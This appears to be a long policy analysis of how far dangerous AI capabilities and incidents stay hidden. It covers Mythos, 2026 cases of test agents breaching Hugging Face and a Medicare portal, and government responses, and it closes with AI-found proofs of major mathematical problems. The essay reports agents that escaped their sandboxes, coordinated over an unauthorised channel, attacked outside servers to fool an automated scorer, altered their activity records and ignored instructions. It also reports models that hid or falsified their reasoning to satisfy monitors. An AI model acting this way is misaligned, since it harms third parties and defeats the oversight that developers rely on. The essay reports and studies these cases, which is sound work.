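Mythos is a poor test of whether a dangerous capability can be hidden, because Anthropic chose to disclose it. The company briefed officials, invited outside testers and shared the model with dozens of organisations, which increased the number of people who could talk. A developer trying to keep Mythos secret would have done none of this. As far as the public record shows, the staff, officials and customers who knew about the model kept it secret for a month.

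If Anthropic had stayed silent, competition would still have limited what it could hide. GPT-5.5's results became public 65 days after Anthropic began to use Mythos widely, and from then on anyone could know that AI models could carry out such attacks. The public would still not have known that Anthropic had such a model, how many flaws it had found or what it was doing with them.

The public learned of Mythos in time to debate a general release, but too late to debate the model's use inside Anthropic or the choice of the first partners. Anthropic was also unusually cooperative with governments, telling them what the model could do and offering them a way to prepare. Even so, CISA was still waiting for access in June.

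## AI agents that attacked outside systems during tests, 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each admitted that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody at the companies had ordered the attacks, and OpenAI did not notice those by its own agents for days or weeks. The earlier cases mostly concerned people who knew a secret and chose whether to tell it, but here a developer could also be silent because it did not yet know what its agents had done.

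### What the agents did

In July OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity problems, some of which may have been impossible to solve. The agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

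OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' records. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages over a channel OpenAI had not authorised, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). About 700 of these agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were not looking for the test answers, because they had already found a way to fake them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

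A few weeks earlier, on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

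OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. However, it told the Australian government by email that the agent had read internal program files and created a small test file on the server. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* mentions some doubt about whether this was a hack or only a case of reading published information, but the actions OpenAI described go well beyond reading a public page.

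Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in July. By late August, Meta had also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

In an earlier, milder incident, an unreleased OpenAI model got onto the internet and posted its test results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, although OpenAI had told it to keep them private. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI then took the model out of use, improved its safeguards and put it back to work inside the company. OpenAI did not tell the public until at least ten weeks after the incident.

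### How long the public went without knowing

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's model and GitHub | By about 11 May | 20 July | At least 10 weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agent and Medicare | 18 June | 23 September | 97 days | Australia's prime minister |
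| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (the attacker) | 8 and 13 days from the start | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

The dates for the Hugging Face and Medicare cases are good enough to show how long OpenAI did not know and how long it knew but kept quiet. The Medicare figures may be off by a day because of time zones.

| Period | Hugging Face | Medicare |
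|---|---|---|
| From the start of the attack until OpenAI noticed | 12 days | At most 55 days |
| From then until OpenAI told the victim | At most 1 day | At least 29 days |
| From then until the public knew | 1 day | At least 42 days |

OpenAI was very slow to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it hid almost nothing once it understood what had happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the authorities before OpenAI came forward. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible, and publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

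In May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using the unauthorised channel and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool reported suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the agents but decided not to stop the test. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

The agents also altered records of their own activity so that the scorer would not catch them cheating. They seem to have been trying to deceive the scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, but a developer that relies on such records could also be misled.

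OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but the company did not write to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

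His explanation is plausible but does not excuse a four-week delay, during which OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government portal that the government did not know about. Once Services Australia had read the email, its staff needed only a few days to confirm the weakness. If OpenAI had sent even a short warning in August, they could have started repairing the portal a month sooner.

The Australian government added to the delay. OpenAI had sent its warning in the middle of the night to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Messages tabled in parliament show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, in a speech at the United Nations in New York. Hollingworth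 (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that he also complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the slow disclosure. According to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, Australian officials were furious about the wait.

### Who ended the silence

Journalists were the first to report Dolly, the gene-edited babies and Mythos, but not any of these four incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack on itself but could not identify who was responsible. In the other three incidents, the victims or the public depended on the developer to disclose what had happened. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

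The one attack that a victim detected, against Hugging Face, seems to have led to the exposure of others. It prompted OpenAI to look through old test runs, where it found the Medicare breach. Anthropic's disclosure came only nine days after OpenAI's admission, and Meta's followed within weeks. It is harder to say whether Anthropic and Meta would otherwise have kept quiet or would never have looked.

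In July the blogger Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, correctly suspected that there had been other serious incidents that nobody yet knew about. By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activity, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some agents had got round other organisations' access controls. Others had merely cluttered websites with posts, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". In 53 instances agents had uploaded user-supplied images to hosting sites, at links the sites did not list publicly.

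By the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations. It was reviewing its test runs back to November 2025, using about 7,000 chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A smaller developer might be unable to afford such a search, and a developer that does not search will not find incidents to disclose. There were therefore probably more incidents than are known.

These cases are strong evidence that dangerous AI behaviour does not automatically become known. An attack leaves traces on the victim's computers, but the victim has to notice them and then work out where they came from. Hugging Face, a technology company attacked by hundreds of agents, was more likely to do this than Services Australia, where a single agent read some files and left.

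### What companies and investigators did

OpenAI's first measures were voluntary. By late August it had paused some work on its models and delayed its next major release, Astra, which it began to release on 3 September. Later that month the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. These pauses show that a developer can stop work when it chooses, but OpenAI also decided when each pause should end.

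OpenAI also changed how it reports such events. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary procedure for investigating and disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend. OpenAI released six reports with the framework. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes and made up data. Kwon said in October that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately.

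After the attack, Hugging Face could not use the best American models to investigate its attackers, so it turned to Chinese ones. Platformer reports that frustration over this led Nvidia and more than 40 other companies and organisations to form an alliance to share open security tools.

American officials opened several inquiries. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. In September, according to Axios, Senator Josh Hawley began investigating the breach. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, though Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

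Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, the day of Albanese's announcement. The Associated Press reported their warning that AI could be a risk to everyone. The briefing did not oblige any government to act, and the UN took no action of its own.

### Australia's response

OpenAI apologised to Australians on 29 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). A week later it sent Kwon to the parliamentary hearing in Sydney, after Altman had declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes that Altman would have drawn much more attention. Kwon apologised again and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal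 and state government websites.

The Australian government set up a task force and ordered a rapid review of its own systems. By November it was also considering an AI safety body and criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain offences, according to Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*. Such a law would have to define negligence, specify how far a developer is to blame for what its agent does on its own, and apply to companies in other countries.

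The Australian government hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. At the beginning of December it had taken domestic measures but had no new binding rule. The tabled documents came out on 23 November only because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them, so voters learned about the government's handling of the breach two months after they learned of the breach.

### The White House accord

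On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order on AI, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

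The accord did not simply disappear after the signing. On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board should have met to review compliance.

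The controls are meant partly to keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face, so the incidents probably influenced the accord's implementation. But the minimum standards are internal, the White House said only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board review on time, and a company that ignored the accord would not be breaking a law. On the scale used for the earlier cases, the accord is a domestic measure.

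### State laws that would have missed the attack

Three American states had passed laws on frontier AI by the end of July, but none was a response to the attacks. California's SB 53 was already in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and Illinois had recently approved SB 315. California and New York require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but set no minimum standard for managing those risks. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate.

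California also receives regular reports on internal use, usually every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these reports public, but companies opposed this and legislators removed the requirement. One adviser in the governor's emergency office reviews the reports and cannot compel a company to change anything. Transformer reports that the AI policy specialist Mackenzie Arnold thought the Hugging Face attack would not count as a reportable incident under any of the three laws. If he is right, OpenAI had no legal duty to tell state officials that hundreds of its agents had attacked another company.

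### The United States and China

On 25 September, after Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments. Their texts are almost the same, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The next exchange was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

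Such a channel could be useful when an agent escapes. If the target in June had been a Chinese government website, Chinese officials might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. The American government could have quickly explained what happened, but only if it knew about the incident. Even OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for weeks. The channel therefore depends on developers detecting what their agents do and reporting it.

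Trump and Xi met again in November at a summit in Shenzhen. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work on the dialogue there and share good practice for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

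This is international agreement of a sort, and it came much faster than agreement did after the atomic bomb or Sputnik. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit anything, which was the hard part in 1946.

### Whether warning shots change anything

People who worry about AI often hope for a "warning shot", an incident that does limited harm but convinces governments of a greater danger. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, argued against this hope in a 2022 essay, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. His main example was Covid-19, which killed millions of people, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few people had a financial stake in that research, whereas AI is worth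 a great deal to powerful companies. Soares reasoned that governments that had failed to ban the research would not succeed in the harder case of AI.

The comparison with Covid-19 is inexact because nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, while scientists still disagree about whether research had anything to do with the pandemic. The pandemic was therefore at most an ambiguous warning about laboratories.

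People can still disagree about what such an attack means, and it is less effective as a warning if many of them blame a configuration error. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and perhaps set up its test badly, and AI models had been cheating on tests for years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* concedes all of this but argues that people who deny that a misaligned AI went rogue are missing the point.

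The opposing view is that visible harm helps politicians act, because voters understand a break-in more easily than a forecast. Thinkable Review adds that legislators can force the right people to solve the problem by making them liable, without having to decide whether an AI has "gone rogue". It welcomes Bessent's insistence that creators are responsible for what they build and his refusal to let OpenAI blame "a bunch of agents".

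Some of the record supports this view. The accord came from an administration that dislikes regulation, 70 days after OpenAI's admission. Australia began to consider criminal penalties for AI companies after an incident that, as far as anyone knows, exposed no patient data. In November, US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to a warning about losing control of AI from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, not to a particular break-in.

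It is unclear how much of this the attacks caused. The US government was already setting up a voluntary testing programme after Mythos, and AI companies' staff were warning about unreleased models. ChinaTechNews links the dialogue between the US and China to weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, a broader cause than any one incident.

The record so far supports Soares on the main question, whether a warning would slow development. Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching. Federal officials asked companies for auditors and committees, but Congress had passed no law in response to the attacks by early December. However, five months is a short time, and these attacks did little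 lasting damage. A worse attack might change Trump's mind, but people who expect this should say in advance how bad it would have to be, because otherwise no weak reaction could count as evidence against them.

The reactions also differed according to what each government had to lose. Australia was a victim and has no frontier developer. It wants American AI companies to invest there, but it would give up much less than the United States by being strict. An Australian law could require OpenAI to report a breach promptly, which might have shortened the four weeks of silence over Medicare, but it could do little to slow the development of models in California. The American government had far more power to slow that development, but it also had the most to lose by doing so.

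## Mathematical discoveries by unreleased AI models, 2026

Between September and November 2026, unreleased AI models produced proofs for two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI also published hundreds of smaller results from such a model. These cases test the prediction that nobody could hide an AI that makes scientific discoveries. The results became public within days or weeks, but the companies had still not released the models in late November.

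Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the equations break down because a tiny part of the fluid moves infinitely fast. On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that singularities can occur in three dimensions. The proof involves an outside force acting on the fluid, which the prize problem permits if the force is smooth. The result has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and are not perfectly smooth.

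Much of the approach came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one with a singularity, but the force driving the combined flow was no longer smooth. OpenAI's agents seem to have removed this last obstacle.

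The company had begun only a week earlier, on 1 September, when it heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems and set a new model to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices.

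The rumours exaggerated the progress of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who was working on fluids in a personal capacity. By 22 August they had a proof of a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They wanted to take their time writing it up, but when they learned that OpenAI had heard about their work, they rushed out three papers late on 7 September, 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for one of them, which he called "AI slop".

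Buckmaster said that OpenAI had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who worked for a rival. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called his allegations "false and inflammatory". Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's tools, and Buckmaster suspects that the company or its agents learned about their work that way. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use these tools for unpublished work. Nobody has proved Buckmaster's suspicion, but AI companies clearly could learn other people's secrets as well as keep their own.

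### The October manuscripts

Later in September OpenAI said that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, but did not name them. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems, and a claimed answer to an algebra question that had been open since the 1940s.

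Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that, the day after release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. At that time, about 42% of the main results had a proof that a computer could check. Experts still had to read the arguments for the rest, and OpenAI warned that some might contain errors.

### The Riemann hypothesis

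The points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero show how far the prime numbers deviate from an even distribution. These points are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from the negative even integers, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Many results in number theory depend on this hypothesis or a more general version of it.

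Anthropic announced in August that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros satisfy it, up from the previous best of 41.6%. The company did not expect the same methods to lead to a full proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from these methods to a full proof, even on a very optimistic view.

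Three months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof, using a different approach. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes Alpöge's list of the steps, which starts in October and ends on 16 November with the generalised version. He said he had the main result late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it. He published the proof on 20 November. The next day, the organisations behind Lean, the language he wrote the proof in, and Mathlib, its library of known mathematics, certified it as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in it.

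Few people expected the solution, even though Anthropic had said publicly that it was working on the problem and outsiders had seen some of the project's earlier results. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

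### Checking a proof without seeing the model

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which can take years. Formal proof checking requires the theorem and the proof to be written in a language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms. A small program then checks every step, regardless of who or what wrote it. Anyone with a copy of the file can therefore confirm a result without seeing the model, knowing the prompts or trusting the company.

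Formalising a proof used to be slow. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project in which software engineers volunteered a few hours at weekends to help formalise a classic theorem about primes. After OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof, another model formalised it in 17 hours. Alpöge's file has about 17 million lines, and dozens of people compiled it successfully within two days.

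After a proof passes a formal check, people must still confirm that the theorem in the file is the famous problem, not an easier one that resembles it, and that the author has not added an extra assumption. Confirming the statement was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of it for the Mathlib library long before anyone had a proof to fit to it. Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version when checked with two comparison tools.

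Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). His check also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians would like to extend it. Because a bug in Lean could in theory let a false proof through, the reviewers also ran separate checkers written in other programming languages, all of which accepted the proof.

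OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also passed Lean's check, and most mathematicians NPR contacted believed it. But the proof is 166 pages long and very hard to read. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, reports that people have not yet verified it as confidently as the Riemann proof. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution of their own.

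### How much the models did alone

The prediction is about AI that makes discoveries on its own, and a proof checker cannot show how independently a model worked. For Navier–Stokes, people chose the problem, organised the agents and had reason to think a solution was within reach. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI presents its paper as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models.

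Alpöge contributed even more to the Riemann proof. He started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, which proved an analogue of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his explanation of them might make no sense. In December there was still no complete account that a person could read.

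The October results are the closest to independent discovery. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single agent had produced nearly all of them in response to a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts or name the model, so outsiders can be more confident that a theorem is true than that an AI found it unaided. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland said people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

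### Why the results came out and the models stayed in

The companies and mathematicians published quickly:

| Result | When its authors had it | When they published it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations, Buckmaster and Alpöge | By 22 August | 7 September | At least 16 days |
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | 4 September at the earliest | 8 September | At most 4 days |
| October manuscripts, OpenAI | Partly by 21 September | 6 October | At least 15 days |
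| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude | 15 November | 20 November | 5 days |

Mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever publishes first, so a secret proof loses much of its value if a rival may be close. OpenAI heard of its rivals' progress within ten days after they completed the Euler proof, and each side then hurried because of the other. A solution to a famous problem also advertises the model that found it. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about its October release had urged AI companies not to turn results into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

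The sale of Anthropic's shares seems to have delayed the Riemann announcement slightly. The shares began trading on Thursday 19 November, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge suggested he had waited until then. He wrote that there was "a constraint to respect", called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it was false. Publishing the day after trading began could still help Anthropic, but if the company had only wanted to raise its share price, it would have preferred the news a week earlier.

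Competition does not always make a result public. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and showed it to other mathematicians months before the public heard of it on 20 November, a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking the draft.

Anthropic was more careful with a result that might have helped attackers. On 30 November it published four papers on lattice cryptography, a way of protecting data that should resist future quantum computers. One described a new attack found with unreleased Claude models. The company had first shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. Rumours spread among researchers after a workshop in mid-November, and some people feared that an AI company could break the encryption the internet depends on, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack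 advanced encryption* (2026).

The attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne said there had been little reason to keep such a harmless result secret for so long (*Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, The Straits Times). Anthropic may have needed the time to establish that the result was harmless. It has not said when it first had the result, so it is unclear how long the result was kept secret.

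A company risks little by publishing a proof, because nobody can rebuild the model from it. OpenAI was using its model by 1 September and had not released it by 24 November, 12 weeks later. In September OpenAI described the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model, and said training was continuing. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI was working on a responsible release but gave no date. Because OpenAI had disclosed that the model existed, it was a shallow secret in Pozen's terms.

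### Staff fears about unreleased models

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in some internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

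The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to never release the best models and sell only products built on them, which would make the gap between what the companies have and what the public can examine permanent. Some staff also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

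OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", a claim supported by the summer's attacks by agents that were being tested. The spokesperson added that the company might hold back even when this was costly. In early December Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety.

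The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests they described. But many sources from two competing companies spoke, and neither company's published reply denied that the problem was serious. The article also shows that secrecy about these models was incomplete. The public learned of the staff's fears while the companies were still using the models internally, but not which models had misled their monitors or how often.

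### Why people may not believe a true announcement

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, according to The Decoder.

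Less than a year later, OpenAI claimed to have solved more than 100 problems without naming them. Mathematicians complained again, although this time the company had results. The earlier Erdős claim was good reason to wait for the proofs. Even the Riemann announcement included a misleading figure. Alpöge said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later apologised and said this was a joke, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still repeated the figure in December.

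Formal checking ended the doubts about the Riemann proof in a day. Officials have no comparable test for a warning that an unreleased model deceives its monitors or could help someone build a weapon, so they have to judge it partly by the company's record. A company that has exaggerated before may not be believed when it is right. Testing by outside experts would help, as it did with Mythos, but the developer has to give them access.

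### Who reacted

Mathematicians reacted first, mostly to the companies' behaviour. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement on 11 September criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded on 21 September by announcing an independent advisory group, but said the group would not advise on how fast the company pursued new results. Maynard, who had signed the statement, was excited by the Riemann proof in November but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI had produced it and that no human yet fully understood it. In *The Observer*, Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which would be a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering.

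The Clay Institute has not decided whether to pay Alpöge. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era". According to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, he also told the BBC that mathematics is the canary in the coal mine for science and society, and that he worries about whether AI systems will do what people intend.

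Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for many years, made the same comparison more urgently, likening the proof to a private company announcing a huge stock of enriched uranium. He wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the sign of dangerously advanced AI. *Understanding AI* replies that skill in mathematics and programming may not carry over to less abstract work. Both views are reasonable, and the proof cannot settle the matter because it shows only what the model did on one problem with an expert's help.

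American legislators responded to the staff warnings, not the proof. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. The discoveries may have contributed indirectly to this response, since Mills cited them as evidence of how powerful the hidden models were.

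No government is known to have adopted a law, order or budget because an AI proved a theorem. The proofs harmed nobody and gave no country an obvious military advantage, and no ministry is responsible for number theory. Governments have more reason to care about cryptography. The American government saw Anthropic's lattice results before the public did, but the only public advice afterwards came from the company and the cryptographers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces the company's recommendation to keep moving to the new encryption standards and use systems that can switch encryption methods quickly.

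The Arabic article *كيف ساعد الذكاء الاصطناعي في هز أسرار التشفير* (2026) reports that in July Claude Mythos Preview helped find a mathematical flaw in HAWK, a method of signing digital documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets encryption standards, later dropped HAWK from its list of candidates. If this is right, a government body acted on an AI's discovery, but only as part of its routine work of rejecting weak methods. It took no action concerning the model.

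## Whether a hidden AI data centre could be found

OpenAI and Anthropic announced what their unreleased mathematical models had done. A government with a similar model could keep its whole project secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons, but it would need somewhere to put a great deal of hardware. Suppose a state secretly gathers chips with the computing power of 100,000 H100s at one site and trains a model there.

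### What the project could train

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a long training run might use 40% of that capacity. The whole site would then manage

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second.

The largest known training run as of September 2025 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the site could match it in

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

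At the same efficiency it could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, whose low cost alarmed investors in January 2025, in about a day.

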